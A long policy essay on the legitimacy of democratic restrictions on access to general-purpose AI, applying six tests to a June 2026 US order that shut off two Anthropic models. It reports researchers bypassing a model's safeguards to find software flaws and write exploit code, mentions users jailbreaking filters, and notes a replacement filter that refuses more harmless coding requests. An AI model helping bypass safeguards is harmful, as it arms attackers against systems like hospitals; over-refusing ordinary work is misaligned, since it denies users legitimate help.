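# Whether Democracies May Restrict Access to General-Purpose AI, and What a Freedom-Based Alternative Would Require

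## What access to general-purpose AI means, and who decides it now

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that can do a very wide range of tasks, most of which its makers did not choose in advance. One model can draft a contract, translate a letter, work through a chemistry problem and write software. The European Commission gives the EU AI Act's legal definition, under which such a model "displays significant generality", performs many distinct tasks competently, and can be built into many different products. American state legislators use the term "foundation model" for much the same thing.

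The breadth of general-purpose AI makes rules about access to it hard to judge. Restricting a pesticide affects farming, while restricting a general-purpose model affects everyone who would have used it, whatever their purpose, and most of them mean no harm. Governments have still begun to make such rules, and companies make them routinely, because some of the models' capabilities are dangerous if misused. Whether a democracy has the right to restrict access, and what it would need if it chose wide access instead, depend partly on what access consists of and who controls it.

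### Models, weights and compute

Developers train a model by running a huge body of text and other data through a program and repeatedly adjusting its weights until its outputs improve. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a weight as a number that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs turn into outputs. A large model has billions of weights, stored in a file that people can copy. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run a copy of the model, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

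"Compute" means the chips and data centres needed to train and run a model. In New York, California and Illinois, a model counts as a "frontier" model once its training has used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A chip performing 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to do that many, and ten thousand such chips would take about four months. Few organisations can pay for that much compute, which is one reason so few make the strongest models.

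A capability is something a model can do, regardless of how people use it. One example is finding flaws in software. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that by mid-2026 the strongest models could find previously unknown flaws and write working code to exploit them. A hospital's security engineer might ask a model to list the weak points in the hospital's code so that the hospital can repair them. An extortionist with a copy of the code might ask for the same list, perhaps in the same words. A developer who wants to help the engineer and refuse the extortionist needs information about them that the request does not contain.

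### The grades of access

The fullest access to a model comes from holding its weights, as its developer does. If the developer publishes the weights, making the model "open-weight", everyone with suitable hardware has the same access. Anyone with the weights can retrain the model, remove its safeguards and run it in private, and the developer cannot take back weights it has published.

Next is an unfiltered service, in which the developer keeps the weights on its own machines and users send requests over the internet. The model answers whatever it can. Users cannot alter the model, and the developer can end the service at any time, but these limits may matter little to someone who only wants a particular answer. Just Security, an online forum on law and policy, gives the example of a foreign user who prompts an American model to produce missile-guidance code without access to its weights.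 *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, describes how users can go further through "distillation", which means sending a model a massive number of questions and training their own model on the answers.

In a filtered service, the developer adds safeguards that block some requests. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, released Fable 5 as a filtered service in June 2026, with safeguards meant to limit certain cybersecurity tasks. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* lists searching for software vulnerabilities among these tasks, so Fable 5 might well have refused the hospital engineer's request.

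Below that is a service for vetted users only. An arrangement that gives vetted users more capability than the general public is usually called "tiered access". Later the same month, the US government approved Anthropic's Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Where this grade ranks depends on the user, because an organisation on the list may get more than any filtered service would give it, while a small hospital that is not on the list gets nothing.

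At the last grade, outsiders have no access because the developer never released the model or has withdrawn it, though the developer's own staff nearly always still do. The New York, California and Illinois laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. A company that uses its strongest model only in-house has therefore not deployed it and need not publish the report required with a new release. A large developer must still report serious safety incidents to the state and send it periodic summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use.

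### Where a restriction can take hold

The earliest point at which governments control access to AI is the supply of chips. The US Commerce Department has fairly regularly written to individual American exporters that they need a licence to send chips or chipmaking equipment to China, according to another Just Security article. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went further by capping chip exports country by country and controlling exports of model weights, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May. Chip controls don't distinguish between uses, so a country that cannot get the chips cannot train a model for medicine either.

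A state could also forbid or license training runs above a certain size. The 10^26 threshold would be an obvious cutoff, but the three American state laws use it only to determine who has to file and publish documents. After training, the developer decides whether to offer the model to outsiders and in what form. This release decision is the last point at which a restriction can cover everyone at once. If the weights are released openly, access can't be restricted at all after that.

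A developer that keeps the weights and runs a service can restrict access at two more points, the user's account and the individual request. It can admit users by identity, profession, employer or country, but only if it knows these things about them. When a US order of June 2026 required Anthropic to shut out foreigners, the company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, and it switched off two models for everybody. A filter can refuse one request and let the same user's other requests through. It is the narrowest of these instruments and probably the easiest to get round, since users look for wordings that slip past it, a practice known as jailbreaking.

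### Rules about access and rules about use

A law against breaking into a hospital's computers is a use rule. It applies equally to anyone who breaks in, whether they used an AI model, learned from a textbook or guessed passwords, and it doesn't affect people who never attack a hospital. A rule that lets only approved security firms use a model to find software flaws is an access rule. If it works, it stops an extortionist, but it also stops the hospital's engineer, a student and a curious retiree. The difference is that a person with an entirely lawful purpose can still break an access rule.

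Company policies blur the line between use rules and access rules. A clause in the terms of service that forbids hacking reads like a use rule. The filter that enforces it is an access rule, because it blocks requests before anyone has done anything and usually cannot detect what the user intends. When a company closes the account of a customer it has caught hacking, the customer loses access as a penalty for misuse, much as a drunk driver loses a licence. Duties to publish safety documents are neither use rules nor access rules. They bind the developer, and affect users only if the developer changes its mind about a release because of what it would have to disclose.

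A second distinction is between public rules, which governments make, and company rules. Most refusals that users meet come from company rules, and Gilad Abiri's *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes the result as public authority in practice without public authorisation. But the two kinds of rule sometimes overlap. Mayer Brown reports that in June 2026 a second developer released its new models first to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to, although the rule was formally the company's own. In New York, the attorney general will be able to seek penalties from large developers that fail to follow their own safety frameworks, which gives those company rules some of the force of law.

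### Who can restrict access in December 2026

Three bodies can keep a model from the public or withdraw it: its developer, the US executive (on contested authority) and the European Commission. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models that amount to disclosure requirements.

The developer has the widest power over access. It decides whether to train a model, whether to release it, who may use it and which requests to refuse, and it can withdraw the model without anyone's permission. According to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), outside safety evaluators at most laboratories can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop the developer.

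Congress has not set up a licensing system for AI models, so the US executive has used export-control law. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Under the accompanying regulations, the department may also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. Commerce first used these powers to control access to AI models in the June 2026 order, which it withdrew on 30 June (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). The executive has shown that it can shut off a model in practice, but its legal right to do so is unsettled, because lawyers dispute whether a foreigner who types a question into a model on an American server has received an export.

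Its other instruments are voluntary. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a framework in which developers may give the government access to certain models for 30 days before deployment, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, notes that a classified threshold determines which models qualify. The order includes a disclaimer that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's steps add up to a licensing regime anyway. The staggered June release gives this argument some support, since a request was enough to delay a launch, but a company that refused would not have violated the order. A later accord between the White House and the leading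 laboratories is also nonbinding. Its signatories agreed on 3 December to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

The state laws closely resemble one another and share whole definitions word for word. The first, California's SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, issue a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents (archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) follow the same pattern. The laws differ mainly in the details below, which come from the statutes and from two law firms' summaries, Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026)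 and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Time limit for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
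| Company details on file before deployment | No | Yes | Yes |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York initially had the power to block deployment. The RAISE Act, as the governor signed it in December 2025, barred a large developer from deploying a model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments signed in March 2026 removed the ban, Cooley reports. New York now has only a filing condition, as does Illinois. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This requirement is much weaker than a licence. The statement covers names, addresses, major owners and contacts, and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* contains no ground for rejecting one because the model is dangerous. A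 developer that fails to file in New York risks a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, and the duty to file applies only to developers with annual revenues above $500 million.

The European Commission has the clearest statutory power of any government body on the list. Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, it may request that a provider restrict a general-purpose model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". The same article lets it request lesser safety measures, but only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. That condition does not apply to requests to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If a provider does not comply with a request, the Commission may fine it under Article 101 up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has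 had these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. Before making a request, it may also open a dialogue with the provider and make any commitments the provider offers binding. Providers do not need the Commission's approval before a release, so in most cases it would act on a model that people were already using. A provider can switch off a hosted service, but a recall of published weights would bind only the provider and would not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

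## What gives a democratic state the right to restrict a technology

A state may have the legal power to withhold a model, as the European Commission does, without having shown that anyone ought to accept its use of that power. Whether people ought to accept it is a question of legitimacy, the right to make and enforce a rule. A state can have this right even when the rule is a mistake. Critics of AI policy often call a rule illegitimate when they mean that it is unlawful, unpopular or unwise, which are different complaints.

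### Legality, popularity and being right

A rule is legal if valid law permits it. Legality seems to be part of legitimacy, but it can't be all of it, because a parliament could follow every procedure correctly and still reserve the best models for members of the ruling party. *Legitimate, but unjust; just, but illegitimate* (Langvatn, 2016) reconstructs the philosopher John Rawls's view that legitimacy depends on who made the decision, whether they had the authority to make it, what procedure they followed, and whether the procedure and result are just enough. A good rule can be illegitimate on this view. If a minister with no statutory power orders a developer to withdraw a dangerous model, the public may be safer, but the minister had no right to give the order. An unjust law can also be legitimate if authorised lawmakers adopted it in the recognised way and the injustice is not too great.

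Companies don't gain authority by being right either. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the world should "accept some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits and people's agency. Austin objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice, an objection that would hold even if Altman had judged the trade-off perfectly.

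People often cite a policy's popularity instead of its legitimacy because popularity is easier to measure. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five differently worded national polls in which 55% to 77% of American adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The Trump administration rejected a slowdown anyway. That may have been unwise, but an elected government is entitled to refuse what the polls favour, and voters can punish it for that. Support for slower development is also little guide to who should be able to use the models that already exist.

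One sense of "legitimacy" is closer to popularity. The sociologist Max Weber used the word for people's belief that those in power have the right to rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains. Abiri also uses it this way, and argues that voluntary compliance depends on such belief. Users who think a filter is arbitrary, for example, will probably try harder to get around it. But a government can create this belief through propaganda, so belief alone can't give it the right to rule. Philosophers have offered several accounts of what does give a government that right.

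### Reasons that citizens could accept

Rawls began from the fact that free people go on disagreeing about religion, morality and how to live. They live under coercive laws, in a society they cannot simply leave. Rawls argued in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997) that political power is exercised properly only when officials sincerely believe their reasons are sufficient and reasonably think that other citizens might reasonably accept those reasons too. The underlying standard, which Rawls called the criterion of reciprocity, is that whoever proposes terms must think it reasonable for others to accept them as free and equal citizens, and not because someone has manipulated them or holds power over them. It isn't enough that others understand the reason, since even Michael Servetus, whom Geneva burned for heresy in 1553, could understand why John Calvin wanted him dead.

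A government gives the right kind of reason when it restricts a model because extortionists could use it to shut down hospitals. A hospital's security engineer who loses the model might dispute how much weight the danger deserves, but could accept that it counts. The belief that machine intelligence offends God is the wrong kind of reason, because citizens of other faiths or none have no cause to accept it. Secrecy is also a problem, because if a compulsory rule used a classified threshold, as the voluntary American testing scheme does, users could not tell whether they would have accepted the reasons for it.

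Rawls applied this standard only to constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice, so it would not normally cover a rule about pesticides. It might cover access to general-purpose AI. Every political conception that Rawls counted as acceptable includes measures to give all citizens "adequate all-purpose means to make effective use of their freedoms". A tool that helps with almost any task could plausibly count as one of those means, although people without one can still vote, work and worship. The case for counting it would be stronger if employers and public agencies came to assume that everyone had a capable model.

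Sleat (2015), in *Justice and Legitimacy in Contemporary Liberal Thought*, objects that liberal theorists reduce legitimacy to justice because they derive both from the same principle of equal respect. If so, anyone who finds an access rule unjust must also find it illegitimate, and legitimacy gives the losing side no separate reason to comply. One reply draws on Langvatn, who notes that Rawls accepted in his late work that reasonable citizens disagree about justice itself. A citizen can therefore think a law less just than it should be but still see that it rests on reasonable grounds, and in that case the majority's decision binds that citizen too.

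The reply seems right, but it makes the standard easier to meet. To protect hospitals from attackers, a government could ban AI tools that find software flaws, or it could leave the tools open to everyone so that hospitals can repair their code. A citizen could accept the reasons for either policy. So Rawls's standard rules out some access rules and leaves people to choose among the rest.

### An equal say

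The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that the problem of authority starts when people need a common rule on some matter but disagree about what it should be. They disagree about justice as much as about anything else. Majority voting respects them, he argues, because it gives everyone's view equal weight. Thomas Christiano adds in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that everyone's judgement is fallible and tends to favour their own interests. If one group imposed its own idea of justice, the others would have good grounds to think that it regarded them as inferiors. An equal vote lets everyone see that they are treated as equals, and a person who defies the result puts their own judgement above their fellow citizens'.

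New York banned the deployment of dangerous models and then repealed the ban. It is hard to see how both decisions could have been right, but someone who holds this view, usually called democratic proceduralism, can call both legitimate because each went through an elected legislature and governor.

Executive orders are harder to defend on this view. When the Commerce Department restricted AI models in June 2026, it relied on a law that Congress had passed before those models existed, so the order had only a weak connection to voters. Proceduralists would presumably want the legislature to decide whether the country should have access controls on AI, and officials only to apply them. The public hasn't voted on a company's own access rule, so on this account the company can claim an owner's right to refuse a customer, but no right to govern.

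A familiar objection to resting authority on votes is that a majority could vote to disenfranchise its opponents, or leave them the vote while taking away what they need to organise and persuade. Rawls's criterion of reciprocity excludes the plainest cases, since nobody could offer women, for instance, an acceptable reason for denying them the vote. Christiano similarly argues that a majority's authority comes from public equality, so a majority loses its authority when it uses its power to destroy that equality. Waldron is warier of letting courts enforce such limits against a legislature, because people disagree about which rights participation requires, and courts also settle their own disagreements by majority vote, among far fewer people.

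Whether an access rule exceeds Christiano's limit depends on how it affects the next vote. People who fail to stop a restriction on AI tools for writing attack code can still campaign to repeal it. If a governing party kept a strong model for its own campaign, to draft messages and analyse the electorate, and denied it to everyone else, the opposition could still vote but would have a worse chance of winning. That rule would plausibly exceed the limit even if a majority had approved it.

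### Whether obedience serves the people who obey

Joseph Raz, another legal philosopher, approached authority from the side of the person under it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his view, which he called the service conception, in three theses. According to the dependence thesis, an authority is justified by reasons that already apply to its subjects, whatever it tells them to do. According to the normal justification thesis, someone has authority over you if you would probably act on those reasons better by following their directives than by relying on your own judgement. According to the pre-emption thesis, a directive from such an authority replaces most of your own weighing of the matter rather than adding one more consideration to it.

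A government could meet this condition in two main ways. First, it might know more than the developer about how to act on reasons the developer already has. A developer has good reason not to help extortionists, and an agency that sees attacks on thousands of networks may know better which capabilities they lack. Second, it might solve a coordination problem. A developer that holds back a dangerous model while its rivals release theirs loses customers and prevents little harm, so developers may need a common rule to do what they already have reason to do. On Raz's account, officials who understand a model less well than its developer and solve no coordination problem would have no authority over that developer, even if a statute gave them legal power.

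The same government can also have authority over some people and not others. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz wrote that an expert pharmacologist might not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety. A hospital's security engineer might make the same claim about software flaws. This is a reason to exempt experts from an access rule, but hardly a reason to let people exempt themselves, since many people wrongly think they are experts.

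An unelected committee of brilliant engineers could satisfy the normal justification thesis without consulting the public, and many democrats find that intolerable. Raz's reply, developed in "The Problem of Authority" (2006), adds the condition that authority does not extend to matters where it is more important that people decide for themselves than that they decide correctly. Asking a model about one's faith or politics looks like such a matter, but writing code to disable a power station does not. This condition protects private choices from the committee, but it does not give anyone a say in the rules that everybody has to share. For those rules, Raz's account seems to need supplementing with Christiano's and Waldron's.

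### People outside the electorate

The American order of June 2026 targeted foreigners, who could not vote for the government that issued it. Neither Rawls's standard nor majority voting can easily deal with their exclusion, because each assumes a settled body of citizens. A vote can't settle who belongs to that body, since someone would first have to decide who could vote. Political theorists call this the boundary problem.

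One proposed answer is the all-affected principle, under which everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Robert Goodin argued in "Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives" (2007) that this is circular, because who is affected depends on which decision people make, and that depends on who has a vote. To avoid the circularity, he argued, a democracy would have to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which on almost every question means nearly the whole world. Critics take this as a refutation of the principle, since it would give Brazilians a vote on American interest rates. But Goodin also considered substitutes for a global electorate, such as legal limits on what states may do to outsiders and compensation for those they harm.

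A more modest version would give affected outsiders a claim to reasons and a hearing, but not a vote. *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies's submission to the United Nations' 2026 dialogue on the subject, similarly argues that AI governance will lack legitimacy unless affected people around the world can meaningfully shape it. Raz's account also applies to outsiders, because the normal justification thesis does not make authority depend on citizenship. An American rule could have authority over a user in Kenya if it helped that user act on reasons they already had. A rule meant to keep the user's country technologically behind would clearly fail this test.

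The boundary problem also applies to open access. If the United States leaves a dangerous model available to all, extortionists may use it against hospitals in countries whose citizens had no vote on that decision either. Any American policy imposes something on foreigners, because they have interests both as users and as potential victims.

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, have proposed a way to bring these people in. Landemore and Tang (2026) compare the AI race to a stag hunt in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, an essay published in the magazine Noema that September. In that game, hunters can bring down a stag if they all cooperate, but each can leave to catch a hare, and a hunter whose companions leave goes hungry. Suppose, for illustration, that two laboratories each gain 10 if both slow down, a laboratory that races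 gains 4 whatever the other does, and one that slows down alone gains nothing. A laboratory then does better by slowing down if it thinks the other is more than 40% likely to do the same. It needs that assurance to slow down, but no world government has to force it. Landemore and Tang say that assurance takes verification and a witness whom all sides find credible. Evaluators who are hired by the laboratories and apply the laboratories' own risk thresholds can't reassure a rival government. Landemore and Tang instead propose a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of laboratories and national governments.

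Such an assembly would give people outside the United States and China a hearing, and governments would find it awkward to ignore its reasons. It could also say how much risk people are willing to bear, and *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* judges assemblies exceptionally well suited to that task. But the proposal is about the pace of development, so an assembly could agree on a slower pace without deciding whether a student in Nairobi may use existing models. A seat by lottery also would not amount to a vote, because each person's chance of joining an assembly of 1,000 drawn from eight billion people would be one in eight million, and those left out could not remove the members.

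It would also have no power of its own. A month earlier, Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* had described a related plan, in which a global AI constitution would bind states only as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does, through reputation and over decades. The plan starts with a consultation run by AI models, which could produce a draft within months, followed by live online deliberation and then by national assemblies leading to a global one. The consultation would depend on the AI laboratories' platforms and models. Landemore concedes that its legitimacy would be limited, and cites an Economist investigation which found that leading models often hold more extreme values than the average person in the 88 countries surveyed. The assemblies would need official standing, public money and a commitment to act on their results, all of which have to come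 from governments. An assembly independent of governments might therefore struggle to get anything done.

### Six tests for an access rule

Rawls, the proceduralists and Raz disagree about where authority comes from, but their accounts support overlapping demands on a government that wants to restrict access to AI.

| Test | Question about the rule | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Did elected lawmakers give this body this power? | Christiano and Waldron; Rawls |
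| Public reasons | Has the government published reasons that those who lose access could reasonably accept? | Rawls |
| Proportionality | Does the rule prevent enough harm to justify its cost to lawful users, and would a narrower rule do as well? | Raz; Rawls |
| Equal treatment | Do users who pose the same risk get the same access? | Rawls; Christiano |
| A chance to contest | Can those who lose access get an independent body to reconsider? | Christiano; Raz |
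| End date or review | Does the rule lapse, or go back to lawmakers, on a fixed date? | Christiano and Waldron; Raz |

Proportionality follows from Raz because a rule that burdens people more than it protects them does not help them act on their own reasons. It follows from Rawls because people could hardly accept a burden that a narrower rule would have spared them. Equal treatment allows tiered access only if differences in access match differences in risk. If a large hospital gets a model and a small one with equally good security does not, the government owes the small hospital an explanation.

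The chance to contest a restriction follows from Christiano's premise that everyone's judgement is fallible and partial, including officials'. Raz's pharmacologist also needs it to show that the rule doesn't serve people with that expertise. A court can check whether an official stayed within the law, and opponents of the law itself can go back to the legislature, so judges don't need the power to strike down statutes, which Waldron opposes. Abiri's practical suggestions include short, plain-language letters explaining serious decisions and a predictable way to ask for a review. Abiri also notes that a company's appeals process can make its rules fairer without showing why the company should have the power to make them.

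An end date on a restriction protects later majorities, because a rule that stays in force until someone repeals it favours those who originally wanted it. There is also a reason specific to AI, which is that a government's claim to know better than users rests on facts about particular models and attackers, and those facts can change within months.

In an emergency, a government can meet some of these tests late. If it learns of an attack in progress, it may have to act first and give its full reasons, or hear objections, a few weeks later. It has much less excuse for lacking legal authority, because lawmakers can write emergency powers in advance. The tests should also apply when a government asks a developer to hold a model back, as happened in June 2026. Otherwise officials could avoid all six by making requests that companies are afraid to refuse.

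## A test case: the US order that shut off two models in June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners to defend computer systems. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered the company to keep both models from all foreign nationals, and for most of the next 18 days nobody outside Anthropic could use either.

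### The order and its withdrawal

The order followed a report from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, says that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that it refused.

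Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It had ninety minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which a nonprofit later filed in a related lawsuit. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. The company could not check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The order was an "is informed" letter under export-control law. The government did not publish it, but Bloomberg obtained it and published it on 16 June. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. He did not tell Anthropic what those users might do with the models.

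Commerce relaxed the ban in two steps. On 26 June it let approved organisations, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5. On 30 June it withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited to selected partners, and Anthropic was still working with the government on which others to admit.

Lutnick based the withdrawal on commitments from Anthropic. According to Cyber Security News, the company had agreed to look for and report security risks, to disclose malicious use of the two models, and to work with the government on how it releases these and future models. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also refuses harmless coding requests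 more often.

### What the two sides and their critics said

Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. When the ban ended, Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026).

Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too. It later tested eight other models, including China's Kimi K2.7, and found that all could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it named the models, so anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the test.

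Anthropic accepted government control of releases in principle, writing in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that "the government should have the ability to block unsafe deployments" through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Two days before the order arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties.

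The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objected that the government had imposed export controls on one company while asking only for voluntary testing from others whose models had similar abilities. It also noted that Anthropic had earlier refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous killing or domestic surveillance, and that the Pentagon had then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a sanction that a court temporarily blocked. EFF left open whether the June order was another punishment or a misguided security measure. It accepts that the cybersecurity risks may justify limited regulation, but says the rules must be "rational and evenhanded".

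### The August framework and the September Accord

The executive order of 2 June gave agencies 60 days to write its voluntary framework. On 3 August a White House official told reporters that the framework was finished but would not say what was in it. The official conceded that it was unclassified, but said this did not mean the White House would "broadcast" the details to everyone. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would see them. Axios expected the text to set rules for the government's early access, such as those on confidentiality and cybersecurity. The executive order also provides for "trusted partners", organisations that get a model before the public does.

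On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework's text, terms of participation, participants' names and legal basis. It did not ask for the classified benchmarks that determine which models count. It sued four agencies on 1 September.

The government found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld them all on 30 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). They include the seven-page framework, 28 messages telling AI companies which partners the government had cleared for early access, and a draft executive order, which the government cites as the record covering its legal authority. The government argues that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". The exemption it relies on protects only properly classified information,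 so its use is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August unless someone classified the framework afterwards. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal.

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it is a set of voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. By 31 December, each company must hire an outside auditor and have an internal team monitoring the safety of its models. Control standards and board reviews are due in January, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company that misses a date faces no penalty, according to Faisal (2026) in *Trump's AI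 Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*.

These deadlines do not determine who may use a model, so the Accord is not an access rule. The June order was an access rule, and the August framework works as one whenever it leads a developer to delay a launch or admit only approved partners.

### Applying the six tests

*Legal authority.* Congress gave Commerce power over exports in 2018, and Rozenshtein considers the legal basis for the June order at least plausible. But one of the two provisions that Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence users from specified countries, while the order covered foreigners from every country. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that Commerce has classified cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and that someone using Fable over the internet likewise never receives its weights or code. In January the House passed a bill that would extend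 export controls to remote use, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. The order probably fails this test, though no court has decided. Legion LegalTech, a company that builds on AI models, sued to overturn the order but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

A government may ask companies for help, so the framework needs no statute if developers are free to refuse. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that they are not, because the June order implicitly threatened them all. OpenAI staggered its June release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Its chief executive announced the limited launch as "bad news", and the company waited until July for approval of a broad one. If developers comply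 with the framework because they fear an order like the one Anthropic received, the framework fails this test too.

The order fails the test of public reasons. People who lose access could accept its reason, the fear that hostile intelligence services will use a model for cyberattacks. But the public learned of that reason from a leaked letter, and the government never published the evidence behind it. The framework also fails, because people cannot assess the reasons for rules they are not allowed to read.

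*Proportionality.* Anthropic says the order took a model away from hundreds of millions of people. More than 100 cybersecurity researchers protested that it was hampering defensive work. If Kimi K2.7 could write the same code, Chinese military intelligence lost little when Fable 5 went offline. A new filter eventually dealt with the problem, so Commerce could have tried the narrower remedy of ordering Anthropic to build one by a fixed date. Still, officials had to act on what they knew on 12 June, when they might reasonably have feared that the technique would unlock much more than the report described. A suspension of a few days while experts checked would probably have been proportionate. Eighteen days looks excessive, although most of the public evidence for that comes from Anthropic.

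The framework might pass, because a delay before launch harms users less than losing a service they already rely on, and OpenAI waited only 12 days between its limited release and approval for a broad one. But without the framework's text, outsiders can't tell what else the government requires or whether a lighter review would be enough.

*Equal treatment.* The order fails this test because nationality is a poor guide to risk. If Anthropic had been able to identify users' nationalities, the order would have barred a security engineer at a French hospital but allowed an American extortionist. It also applied to only one developer, and the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. The request to OpenAI weakens the suspicion that officials were concerned only with Anthropic. But that was a request about a model OpenAI had not yet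 launched, whereas the government ordered Anthropic to withdraw one that people were already using.

The government has not disclosed how it chooses trusted partners under the framework. The Center for American Progress points out that the government could secretly approve the Republican National Committee before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that it has done so, but a small hospital that wants early access cannot find out why a larger one got it. The framework fails because excluded users cannot tell whether the government treats similar users alike.

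*A chance to contest.* Anthropic could negotiate with Commerce, and its technical staff met officials the following Monday. But negotiating with the department that issued the order does not replace independent review, and ordinary users could not even negotiate. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the usual statutory rules on judicial review, so challengers can mainly argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech sued on 23 June, and the order ended a week later. The order fails this test, although a court might have heard the case if the ban had lasted. The framework also fails, because an organisation left off a secret list has no decision to appeal. Protect Democracy's lawsuit could force the government to publish the rules, but it could not get anyone access to a model.

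*End date or review.* Commerce ended the order when it chose to and kept the power to bring it back, so the order fails this test. Members of Congress tried to review it in a letter of 18 June, released by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), which asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act requires before it identifies an emerging technology. The department's export-control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, answered in July, after the ban had ended. He told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

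It is not known whether the framework has an expiry date, and Congress does not have to renew it. The executive order also set up GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse in which companies and agencies share information about software flaws. GOLD EAGLE depends on legal protections that were due to expire on 30 September, so the administration had to ask Congress for an extension. That gave Protect Democracy the chance to argue that lawmakers should see how the programme worked before granting one. The framework has no such deadline for renewal and, on what is publicly known, fails this test.

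### The case for secrecy and speed

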